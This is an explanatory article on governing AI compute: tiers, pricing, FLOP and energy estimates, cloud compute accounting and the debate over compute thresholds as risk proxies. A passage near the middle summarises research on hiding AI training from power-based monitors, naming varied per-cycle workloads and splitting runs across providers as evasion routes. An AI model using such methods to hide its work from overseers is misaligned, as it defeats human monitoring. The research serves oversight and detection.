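# Tiered authorisation and escalating cost for AI compute requests

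## What a compute governor decides

A compute governor is a rule or system that determines whether an AI workload may run, on which model or hardware, and at what price. Examples include the usage limit on a chatbot subscription and the export licence a chipmaker needs to ship advanced processors to certain countries. A compute request may be a single question to a model, a job that occupies a computing cluster for weeks, or an order for the chips themselves.

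### Training, inference and the units

Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits a huge body of text or other data. Inference uses the finished model to respond to a request. A training run takes far more compute than any one response, but inference takes more in total because popular services respond to so many people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference makes up 90% of its workload.

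A model's parameters are its internal numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *AI token policies*, a guide from the software vendor Prediction Guard, puts a 100-word English document at roughly 133 tokens.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A US executive order, since revoked, set 10^26 FLOP as the threshold at which developers had to report a training run. If everyone on Earth did one sum a second without sleeping, they would need about 400 million years to reach that total. Energy is measured in watt-hours, and one watt-hour is what a one-watt device uses in an hour. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, less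 than a television uses in nine seconds. A large AI cluster can draw dozens of megawatts, which Sastry and colleagues compare to the demand of tens of thousands of American households.

### The life of a request

A requester first declares what it wants to run. Davis's *64.8% Energy Savings* describes a small open-source compute governor and includes a sample declaration. In it, a program requests a model of 1.5 billion parameters to summarise a report, estimates that it will need 500 tokens, and reports 50 watt-hours available, a battery at 65% and working cooling. The governor returns one word, "MEDIUM". For whole clusters, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies ask for the intended use of any hardware configuration large enough to train a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability).

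Declarations can be mistaken or false, so the operator also needs its own measurement. OpenAI, which sells access to its models through a programming interface (API), counts each request against the customer's limit as the larger of two numbers, the maximum number of tokens the customer declared or an estimate based on the number of characters sent. A customer who declares too much therefore uses up its allowance faster, while declaring too little gets it a truncated answer. For rented clusters, the operator can multiply the number and type of chips by the hours billed to get a ceiling on the compute the customer could have used. This method is cruder but hard to cheat. Operators can also estimate energy use in advance. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that energy use closely follows the length of the answer, and that software can predict this length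 from the prompt.

The governor then uses the measured value to assign the request to a tier, a band in which every request gets the same treatment. Davis sorts individual requests by model size, with separate tiers for models under one billion parameters, from one to seven billion, and above seven billion, plus a tier for refusals. OpenAI instead sorts the organisations making requests, which move up through tiers named Build, Launch and Grow as their total purchases pass set thresholds. Sorting requesters is less work because it doesn't have to be repeated for every call, but it puts harmless and harmful questions from the same account in the same tier.

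The decision itself has more shades than yes and no:

- Grant the request as it stands.
- Downgrade it to a cheaper model. The gateway in T-Systems' *Model Governance*, the manual for a platform that runs AI agents, estimates the cost of each call and blocks any that breaks a cap, but first tries a fallback model if the administrator has named one that fits the budget.
- Delay it. When a customer sends requests too fast, OpenAI can return an error that includes the number of seconds to wait. Large jobs that are not urgent can go into a batch queue.
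- Charge more. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy of controls on inference, notes that OpenAI adds a surcharge on newer models for customers who choose the region for their project.
- Deny it, ideally with an entry in a log that someone reads.

Once the workload runs, metering replaces the estimate with a count. This matters more now that many models reason at length before answering, because a one-line question can generate thousands of tokens that the user never sees. Ansari surveyed the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four meter tokens for each call and list reasoning tokens separately. None reports the energy a request used, so anyone who wants to govern by energy through these services has to estimate it.

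The last step, which many requests never reach, is revocation. Heim and colleagues judge it highly feasible for a cloud company to cut off an account, since the company controls both the machines and the software that manages them. Many companies already do this. Milder options include stopping one workload, reducing the customer's share of the hardware, or imposing a fine. Cutting off a particular model is much harder, because the cloud company would have to look at the customer's code or data to know which model was running. A seller can't revoke access to a chip it has already shipped unless the chip has a built-in means of control.

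### Where a governor can sit

The closest place to the user for a compute governor is the organisation's own gateway, the software that routes its calls to AI models. The gateway has access to the most information, including the text of the request, the employee, the project and the remaining budget, but it misses calls that take another route. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026) reports a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that some office workers write early drafts in Microsoft 365 Copilot because it does not count against their token budget, and save the metered tools for harder work.

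Among the companies that supply compute, model providers know far more about what their customers are doing than clouds that rent out hardware. A model provider handles every token, and usually the text as well. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though customers can get approval to keep their content out of them. Heim and colleagues report that a cloud renting out hardware typically collects names and payment details, the type of machine, hours of use, power consumption, and traffic between machines. By design, it does not inspect code or data. Hours of use are much harder for customers to fake than names.

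Such traces still carry some information about the work. Heim and colleagues describe an experiment in which a classifier trained on records of chip use distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if every false alarm leads to a report to a regulator, and that a customer trying to disguise a workload would make classification harder.

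Governments mostly know only what others report to them. They can find large data centres, which cover as much ground as several football fields and need permits and a large power connection, but satellite images do not show which model is training inside. Before the 2023 executive order, Sastry and colleagues write, the US government typically learned of advanced new models only after their public announcement. Governments do, however, have wider reach than any single cloud provider. A developer turned away by one provider can try another unless a rule binds them all, and a government can impose such a rule within its own borders.

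The fourth place is the chip. A hardware-enabled mechanism could limit how many other chips a processor connects to, or require several parties to approve a large training run. With a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of the processor, it can also certify which code ran. It has no information about who is making a request or why. Nvidia already sells chips with such enclaves, but Ansari found that none of the four providers lets customers use them to check the inference they buy. The main advantage of building a rule into the chip is that it still applies after resale, which no contract with the first buyer can guarantee.

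### Quantity and price

A compute governor decides who may run what and how much it should cost. Economists call these quantity rules and price rules, and they are easy to confuse when a limit is set in dollars. Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI — Just Not Too Much* reports that Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month on each of certain AI coding tools. This is a quantity rule because it stops employees from buying more tokens once they reach the limit, without raising the price per token.

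The classic treatment dates from 1974, when the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a central authority should order an amount of something or set a price and let people respond. If the authority knows everything, the choice makes no difference. Write B(q) for the benefit of an amount q and C(q) for its cost. The best amount, q*, is the one where a little more would add as much cost as benefit:

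B′(q*) = C′(q*) = p*

The authority can order the optimal quantity, q*, or announce the price, p*, at which self-interested producers will choose to supply q*. These methods are no longer equivalent under uncertainty, because the authority doesn't know what a fixed quantity will cost or how much producers will supply at a fixed price. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that depends on a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to fly is wasteful, because some could do it far more cheaply than others, but offering a price is worse, because too few planes might come and that would be disastrous.

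He saw no general reason to prefer either instrument, and observed that companies almost never use prices to divide up their own resources. That is still mostly true half a century later. The employers in the IBTimes UK report cap each person's monthly AI spending, at amounts from $250 at some firms to around $2,000 at others.

In practice, there is no sharp line between quantity rules and price rules. A gateway might charge one credit per thousand tokens for requests of up to 10,000 tokens, and three credits per thousand, on the whole request, for anything longer. A request of 10,000 tokens would then cost 10 credits, and one of 11,000 would cost 33. If the upper rate were so high that nobody could pay it, the gateway would in effect refuse any request over 10,000 tokens, so a tier is a price that jumps at a threshold. If that jump were split into more and more small ones, the price would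 approach a smooth curve, such as *n*²/10 credits for a request of *n* thousand tokens. Ten thousand tokens would still cost 10 credits, but 11,000 would cost only 12.1, and a million would cost 100,000. Very large requests would remain out of reach for most people, but no single extra token would sharply raise the price.

Tax economists call a jump of this kind a notch. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, describes one in Jerusalem's 2010 property tax. In one zone, the rate was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, charged on the whole floor area. Crossing the 120-square-metre limit added 1,682.40 shekels to the bill. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some residents bought two adjacent flats below the limit and knocked down the wall between them.

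The same trick works on the gateway, where splitting the 11,000-token request in half cuts the bill from 33 credits to 11. Splitting still saves credits under a smooth price curve, where the two halves together cost about 6 credits and the whole request costs 12.1. Any charge that grows faster than the size of the request rewards splitting, unless the governor adds up what each requester has already used. Heim and colleagues worry that a developer could do this on a larger scale by spreading one training run over several cloud providers, and they want common reporting standards so that someone can total the developer's use across them.

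### Four aims that do not always coincide

Companies usually install a governor to control spending. Bloomberg reports that Google's products alone were processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, seven times as many as a year before, and that Google's chief executive said many companies were "already blowing through their annual token budgets". Electricity is a second reason. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) attributes most of the energy use of large AI deployments to inference, and Davis's governor refuses work when the hardware passes its heat limit or the energy budget is gone. Misuse is a third reason, and OpenAI lists it first among its reasons for rate limits, ahead of fair access and server load. Governments tend to care most about dangerous capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls compute thresholds one of the best options currently available for identifying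 potentially high-risk models that deserve further scrutiny.

A design that serves one of these aims can be close to useless for another. Tiers that rise with spending make sense for planning server capacity, but an attacker with money can pay to move up them. A monthly cap saves an employer money regardless of what the employee types. Davis goes furthest in combining the aims, applying one formula to both safety and energy on the ground that "safe and cheap share the same math". That is sometimes true, but summarising a thousand harmless documents uses a lot of energy, while a short question about how to make a poison uses almost none. Sastry and colleagues count small, specialised models with dangerous abilities among the main limits of compute governance. The US executive order allowed for such models by setting the reporting threshold a thousand times lower for those trained mainly on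 biological sequence data. A governor that sorts by watt-hours alone would put such a model in its lowest tier.

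## What model size, tokens and energy measure, and how well they indicate danger

A compute governor can use model size, token count and energy to estimate how much work a request will give the hardware. Short formulas convert parameters and tokens into FLOP, and running time into energy. These estimates are good enough to distinguish a small request from a huge one, which is most of what a tier system needs, but they are much weaker indicators of danger.

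### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

To process one token, the hardware multiplies each of the model's parameters by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so for inference:

FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about three times as much work per token. The model processes the token in the same way, and then the training software works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again:

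training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In Davis's sample request, a program asks for 500 tokens from a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which takes 2 × 1.5 billion × 500, or 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP. A request for 3,000 tokens from a model of 70 billion parameters takes 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP, which is 280 times as much. The model is 47 times larger and the token count is only six times higher, so a governor that counted only tokens would miss most of the difference.

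Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as 15 billion of the larger requests. A service that answered a billion such requests a day would use that much compute in about two weeks.

The formulas leave out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which is minor for short texts but grows with length. A bigger problem is that many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, the formulas should use the number of active parameters, as *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) does in its model of electricity use. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but activates 30 billion for each token. Its 3,000-token answer takes 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, less than half of what the 70-billion-parameter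 model needs, although the trillion-parameter model is about 14 times as large. A governor would rank it above the smaller model by total size but below it by FLOP. Both rankings are useful, because total size determines how much memory a model occupies and active size determines how much arithmetic it does.

Outsiders usually know neither number for closed models. Elsworth and colleagues cite an estimate for which the research group Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 100 billion active parameters. A company that buys from a closed provider can count its tokens exactly but can only guess at its FLOP.

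### From running time to watt-hours

Energy is power multiplied by time. Garland and Heneghan write it for a single request as:

E = P/3600 × (T_in × t_in + T_out × t_out)

P is the server's power in watts, T_in and T_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and t_in and t_out are the seconds taken per input and output token. Dividing by 3,600 converts the result to watt-hours. This is then multiplied by a factor for cooling and other building overhead, mostly between 1.05 and 1.40, and by a further 1.31 for network equipment, spare machines and uneven demand.

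The hard part of estimating a request's energy use is working out how long it takes. A chip generating text spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory rather than doing arithmetic. Garland and Heneghan's reference chip is Nvidia's H200, whose memory can in theory deliver 4.8 trillion bytes a second. After comparing their model with published speed tests, they settled on 43% of that as realistic. At one byte per parameter, fetching the 70-billion-parameter model takes 34 milliseconds for every token, while the arithmetic takes less than one. If the chip and its share of the server draw 900 watts, and all 3,000 tokens are output, the request takes 102 seconds and uses about 25 watt-hours.

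In practice, an operator would process many requests in a batch, so that each read of the model from memory produces a token for every request. With 64 requests in the batch, the same answer would use about 0.4 watt-hours, ignoring the extra memory that each user's text takes up. The 1.5-billion-parameter request, running alone on the same chip, would use 0.09. The large request therefore uses 280 times as many FLOP as the small one, and 280 times as much energy if both run alone, but only about four times as much energy if the large request shares a batch and the small one doesn't. An energy threshold therefore partly measures how busy the server is, which the requester can't control.

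### What the meters show

Google has published the most detailed measurement of the energy used by a prompt. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for ordinary processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines kept ready for surges, and 0.02 for building overhead. When they counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the figure fell to 0.10 watt-hours. Choices about what to count explain much of the disagreement between published estimates. Elsworth and colleagues found that two methods of measuring the same open model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, gave results that differed by a factor of six.

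Other companies' figures are close to Google's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query in a June 2025 blog post, without saying what it included. Garland and Heneghan also cite a median of 0.31 watt-hours from Microsoft Research. But a few enormous requests can raise an average above the median. Google's median is also unusual, because Elsworth and colleagues ranked the company's models by average energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt, and reported that model's average.

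Model size still greatly affects the energy used per response. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes reporters' estimates of 114 joules (0.03 watt-hours) per response for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 6,706 joules (1.9 watt-hours) for the 405-billion-parameter version. Energy rose 59-fold for a 51-fold increase in parameters, about what the FLOP formula would suggest.

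The energy used by a typical prompt is a poor guide to the total, though. Garland and Heneghan simulated AI use at a university with 20,000 students and found that the most energy-intensive tenth of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical published figure by the number of prompts that people typed gave less than a third of the simulated total. The estimate was too low partly because of these heavy requests and partly because software agents turn one prompt into several calls to the model. In a scenario for 2030 with much heavier use of agents, the simulated total was about 15 times the estimate. These results depend on an assumed mix of tasks, so the finding that this method underestimates energy use is more reliable than the exact factors.

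Ferra.ru's *Анализ* (2026), a Russian news report, relays a similar finding by the South Korean research institute KAIST that one request to an AI agent took on average 136.5 times as much electricity as a plain model's answer. The chips stood idle more than half the time, waiting for outside services while still drawing power. If a plain answer takes 0.3 watt-hours, the agent's would take about 40, most of the 50 watt-hours available to the program in Davis's example.

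Efficiency also improves so fast that a fixed energy limit soon allows many more prompts. Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Elsworth and colleagues. A watt-hour budget set in May 2024 would therefore have allowed 33 times as many median prompts a year later.

### Reserving a budget and settling afterwards

Nobody knows in advance how long a reasoning model will run or how many calls an agent will make, so the governor must approve or refuse a request before its compute use is known. It could reserve an allowance before the request runs, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card for minibar charges.

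A governor can do the same with tokens. Suppose an employee has 10,000 tokens left for the day and sends a 1,000-token prompt, with a limit of 4,000 tokens on the answer, including hidden reasoning. The governor reserves 5,000 tokens and starts the request. The answer uses 1,200 tokens, so the governor deducts 2,200 in total and releases the other 2,800. The employee now has 7,800 left.

Reservations matter most when requests run at the same time. If the governor only checked the balance, the employee could start three such requests at once, because each fits within 10,000 tokens, and together they could use 15,000. With reservations, the third has to wait until one of the others finishes.

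This works only if the server stops generating when the reservation runs out. Stopping a reasoning model halfway uses some of the employee's budget without producing an answer. A larger reservation makes that less likely but leaves less of the budget for other requests. If the governor reserved 50,000 tokens for a model's reasoning, the employee in the example couldn't start the request at all, even if it would probably have used 3,000. The governor could reserve less if software predicted the length of the answer from the prompt. For an agent, reserving tokens for one call at a time, within a budget for the whole task, is more practical than guessing the total at the start.

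Settling the charge afterwards also corrects some false declarations. If a program declares 500 tokens and uses 5,000, it is charged for 5,000, provided that the governor measures usage itself and doesn't rely on the program's report. The governor can also check a declared model size if it controls which model runs. It can't check a declared purpose this way, since a phishing email and a genuine one of the same length cost the same.

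### How cloud providers count compute

A cloud company that rents out hardware has no token count with which to measure a customer's use. Heim and colleagues propose "compute accounting", which estimates, without looking at the customer's code, how many operations the customer has run. The company can calculate either a theoretical or an empirical budget.

The theoretical budget is the maximum computation calculated from billing records (chips × peak speed × hours), multiplied by the share of peak speed that a customer could plausibly reach. Heim and colleagues calculate that a developer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% of their peak speed, to reach the 10^26 FLOP of the former US reporting rule. That figure may be too high, because 40,000 chips would be enough at 34% of the listed speed of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A developer who trained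 with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, could use even fewer. The estimate therefore depends on what the cloud provider assumes about the customer's software.

For the empirical budget, the cloud provider takes readings from its machines. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they have run, and the provider can also measure traffic to and from memory, traffic between machines, and power. Power is the easiest to measure but does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even good readings give only an upper limit on the operations in any one job, because some of them may belong to another job.

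Heim and colleagues want clouds to record how fast a customer can compute as well as the total computation used. A developer could split a training run between clouds to stay below the threshold at each, but it would still need a very fast cluster at every one, and the speed records would reveal this.

Accounting measures how much compute a customer uses, but not what kind of work it is used for. The same amount could go to one large training run, a dozen small ones or a month of answering the public's questions. Cloud providers need workload classification to tell these apart. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the internet. They think providers can probably use such signs to recognise large-scale training and inference, and to distinguish AI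 from graphics or scientific computing. But they warn that an experimental classifier's 95% accuracy may not carry over to real clouds, because the researchers who tested it generated most of the workloads themselves, on a small number of hardware set-ups.

Two papers from autumn 2026 study attempts to disguise a workload. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of a single H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They then tested four ways of disguising training as inference.

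In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the repeating cycle of work that marks AI training in simulated power readings for a whole data centre. When the operator made no attempt to hide, they detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of eight ways to hide training, only wildly varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. It concealed up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day they still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this method also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If these results hold in real data centres, operators will be able to hide training only by using far more compute.

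Dividing training among several providers may be a better way to hide it, since this makes classification less accurate, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Even perfect classification wouldn't show whether a model is dangerous. A model for designing medicines and one for designing toxins, for example, could have nearly identical power traces. Heim and colleagues say that a cloud provider can't currently tell which data a customer trained on, or which safety tests it ran, without seeing the code or data.

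### What belongs in the count

A model's total also depends on which operations are counted. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) worry most about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose widely quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model leaves out the cost of R1, a stronger model used to help train V3.

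The formulas show how large this loophole can be. Training a model of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If a teacher model of 700 billion parameters generated those tokens, that took 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer also trained the teacher, on 15 trillion tokens, that took another 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is about 1,500 times the compute used to train the small model alone.

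Casper and colleagues would count all of this compute, including data preparation and operations that turned out to be unnecessary. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that developers don't cut safety tests to stay under a threshold. They would also exempt the compute behind open models that anyone can download. In the example, if the teacher were another developer's open model, its training would not count, leaving only about 2% of the total. They argue that an open model gives everyone the same starting point for free. This is reasonable if the count is meant to measure what a developer has added, but less so if it is meant to measure what the finished model can do.

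One proposal for keeping the counts reliable is to have developers file itemised reports that auditors can check, and to set separate thresholds for money and compute. A developer can reduce either spending or compute by increasing the other. For example, paying people to write text costs more than generating it with a model, but avoids the large amount of compute the model would need.

### Harmful work on a small budget

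Even if compute were measured perfectly, it would still be unclear whether large amounts of compute and danger go together. To test this, Puri (2026), who works at the research organisation RAND, asked in *Small models, big threats* how little compute a harmful campaign needs. Puri estimated what it would take to repeat real cases with open models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. One case was a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. Another was a 2015 fraud in which criminals impersonated employees of the company Ubiquiti and stole more than $46 million. The others were fake nude images and voice-cloning scams.

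Puri broke each campaign into text, images and speech, and measured the compute each required on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. A simulation then varied the number of messages, their length, the size of the model and the time available. To be careful, Puri widened the ranges tenfold at each end. Most of each range fell within what a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop can do, and ten V100s would provide more compute than the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri estimates that ten second-hand V100s cost a few thousand dollars.

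Puri then estimated the compute for five ordinary jobs, but Puri's own inputs do not support the paper's conclusion that each job takes more than any of the campaigns. If that conclusion held, a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would stop all the ordinary work first. The inputs for the botnet are 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, from models of 2 to 30 billion parameters, which gives a total of 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP under the inference formula. The same calculation for the text of the phishing campaign gives 10^15 to 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP.

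| Workload | Type | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing calls, 20-seat call centre, 8 hours | Ordinary | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for phishing, 8 hours | Ordinary | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Phishing campaign | Harmful | 10^15 to 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Botnet | Harmful | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Recognising objects from a self-driving car, 4 hours | Ordinary | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | Ordinary | 10^17 to 10^18 |
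| Training a recommendation engine | Ordinary | 10^18 to 10^19 |

The botnet ranks above two of the five ordinary jobs, and only the recommendation engine ranks clearly above both campaigns. The figure for email screening also looks too low, because Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens instead of ten million. Correcting the error would raise the figure to about the bottom of the botnet's range.

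The practical conclusion still holds, because it requires only that the harmful and ordinary jobs overlap. No threshold would separate the two groups in the table. The whole botnet would take as much compute as between 24 and 1,400 of the 3,000-token requests to the 70-billion-parameter model, which one busy office could send in a day. That is less than a hundred-millionth of the former US reporting threshold for training.

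It is less clear that small models are good enough for these crimes. Puri admits that this is not fully proven, but cites experiments in which models with 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and people spotted fake voices only about 60% of the time. Small models are also improving quickly. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to reach a modest average score on a set of standard tests fell about tenfold in a year, although developers may have tuned some models for those tests.

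These crimes depended on things that were harder to get than compute. In the phishing simulation, the criminals already have access to company email accounts, and a botnet needs thousands of accounts that the platform doesn't delete. Puri accepts that limits on compute would help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of drones.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

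The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues against thresholds in a well-known 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. According to Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds don't account for what happens after training.

The objection that the relationship between compute and danger is "not monotonic" is much more serious than the objection that it is "not stable". If the relationship is unstable, the amount of compute that makes a model dangerous changes over time, and regulators can update the threshold. If it is not monotonic, a model with less compute can be more dangerous than one with more, and no compute threshold can catch the more dangerous model without also catching the other.

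The tenfold fall in model size that Puri describes is evidence of instability, but it probably overstates how fast the necessary compute is falling. Developers often train small models on more tokens to make up for their size, and Casper and colleagues' method would also count much of the compute used to train a teacher model towards the total for a model distilled from it. The small models trained on biological data that worried the drafters of the US executive order are better evidence for the more serious complaint.

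Hooker's point about what happens after training has become more important since she wrote. A model can now do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute, the compute used in a model's first and longest stage of training, as an example of a proxy that no longer works well. Compute at the time of use now matters more than it did, and so does reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A regulator can account for reinforcement learning by counting the compute from all stages of training. Compute at the time of use is harder to account for, because it comes after the model has been measured against the threshold.

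Ansari suggests that a developer might get the same capability from 10^24 FLOP of training plus heavy inference as from 10^26 FLOP of training alone. If that is right, and the model with less training needs a thousand attempts at each problem, at 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP per attempt, it could work through more than 200 million problems before the extra inference used up the compute saved in training. The approach would therefore use too much compute for a popular chatbot, but it would suit somebody with a single valuable problem, such as a weapon design, very well. It depends on being able to recognise the best attempt, which is easier for a computer program than for a new pathogen.

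Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and recommends a mechanism for updating it. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts and others can check it afterwards. Large amounts also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Tests of a model's capabilities measure danger more directly, but they are expensive and hard to design, and Puri notes that a dishonest developer could train its model to do badly on them. Supporters would therefore use compute to select the few models that get these tests.

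For a filter, missing a dangerous model is a worse error than flagging a harmless one, because a closer review will clear the harmless models but nobody reviews the ones the filter lets through. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for training thresholds to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. If developers learn to train across many small clusters, the threshold may no longer catch the models it was meant for. Regulators could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller ones, though this would be more intrusive.

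Models below the threshold are already dangerous when used for phishing and botnets. Supporters can reply that thresholds were never meant for such crimes. Heim and colleagues expect new capabilities, and their risks, to appear first in the models that take the most compute. A threshold would then let regulators see a danger before it reaches models that need less compute. How useful that is depends on how much time it gives them and on what anyone does with the warning.

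*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some support well-designed thresholds, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use compute only in combination with measures closer to the risk, such as test results. The paper also says that training compute is easy to measure but may predict risk badly, while records of how people use a model may predict it well but are hard to collect.

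That trade-off looks different for a single request than for a training run. Few training runs are very large, and testing the resulting models properly is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to use compute to choose which ones to test. A model provider already has the text of most requests and can screen it with a small classifier for a tiny fraction of the cost of answering, so it gains little by checking the size first.

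## Granting, downgrading and denying requests inside one organisation

A company that runs its own models, or buys tokens through its own gateway, has a simpler problem than a regulator. It wants to get its work done without overspending or overloading its power supply and cooling. Model size, token count and energy use are good measures for that purpose, though they indicate danger poorly.

### The decision step by step

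An in-house governor could handle each request as follows:

1. Read the declared model size, the estimated number of tokens and the energy state (available power, battery charge and whether the cooling works).
2. Check that the requester may use that model and has quota left.
3. Check the hard limits on temperature, power and budget.
4. Pick the smallest model that can do the task adequately, which may mean downgrading the request.
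5. Run the request if it fits within the limits. If it doesn't, queue it when the shortage will probably pass and the requester can wait. Otherwise, deny it.

The governor shouldn't always deny a request that breaks a limit at step 3. If the cooling has failed, it should start nothing. But if the battery is low, a 3-billion-parameter model may fit within the power limit when a 70-billion-parameter one doesn't, so the governor should check that limit again after step 4.

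Companies can already buy software for step 2. Red Hat sells a platform that keeps permission and quota in separate rules. One rule lists the models a team may call, and the other sets how many tokens it may use in a given period. A request must satisfy both rules before it reaches a model. Two teams can therefore have the same quota but use different models, and an administrator can give one team access to a new model without changing either team's quota.

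Step 4, choosing the smallest adequate model, is the hardest because it requires judging how difficult a task is before anyone has done it. The other steps mostly involve comparing numbers.

### A small governor as a worked example

Davis's governor has four tiers:

| Tier | Model size (parameters) | Power | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TINY | Under 1 billion | 5–15 W | Classification, routing, finding keywords |
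| MEDIUM | 1–7 billion | 50–120 W | Summaries, structured output, answers from retrieved documents |
| FULL | 7–70 billion or more | 200–700 W | Complex reasoning, writing code, agents |
| DENY | None | 0 W | Heat limit exceeded or budget used up |

Davis's sample request, the report summary by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, falls in the MEDIUM tier because of the model's size, and no hard limit applies. Even at 120 watts, the tier's maximum, the available 50 watt-hours of solar energy would last 25 minutes, far longer than the summary should take.

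Here the program itself specifies the model size, so the governor has little to decide. A request for 70 billion parameters to do the same job would be harder to handle. To downgrade it, the governor would have to recognise from the description that a smaller model is good enough, and Davis reports no test of how well it does this.

Davis simulated the governor's effect on energy use with 1,000 workloads over 24 hours. The governor assigned 27% of them to TINY, 37% to MEDIUM and 30% to FULL, and denied 6.4%. Total consumption was 0.92 kilowatt-hours, about 65% less than the 2.62 for a baseline. The workloads were simulated and only the energy readings were real, though Davis presents the results as real numbers. The readings come from a public dataset on a microgrid (a small local power network), which has 3,546 hourly readings of solar, battery and grid power. A 24-hour run needs only 24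 of them.

Davis doesn't define the baseline, but every request in it presumably ran on a FULL model and used 2.62 watt-hours. If requests take equally long in every tier and draw power at the middle of the tier's range, the 300 FULL requests would use 0.79 kilowatt-hours, the 370 MEDIUM ones 0.18 and the 270 TINY ones 0.02. The unrounded figures add up to 0.98 kilowatt-hours, a saving of 62%. The mix of tiers alone therefore explains nearly all of Davis's result.

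On the same assumptions, refusals account for about a tenth of the saving and smaller models for the rest. The saving from refusals is also doubtful, since those users got no answer and may ask again later. Davis credits the result to a cost formula originally written to block attacks on AI systems, but any rule that put the same requests in the same tiers, such as a lookup table of model sizes, would have saved the same energy. A company that already matched its models to its tasks would save much less than 65%, because it would already be using less energy.

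The other results raise doubts about how much the microgrid data mattered. Davis reports that the cost of grid power fell from $0.42 to $0.15. Both figures equal the energy used times 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the solar panels and battery seem not to have affected the bill. Peak demand fell from 30,600 to 9,899 watts, but at 30,600 watts the baseline would have used its whole day's energy in about five minutes. The simulation may have added up all the requests in an hour as if they ran at once, since an average of 42 requests arrived each hour and 42 models at 700 watts would draw about 29,000 watts.

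Davis states that sending 64% of requests to cheaper tiers doesn't make the output worse, because most requests don't need a 70-billion-parameter model. That may well be true of many workloads, but Davis reports no measurement of answer quality, which is the biggest gap in the evidence.

### How well routers choose a model

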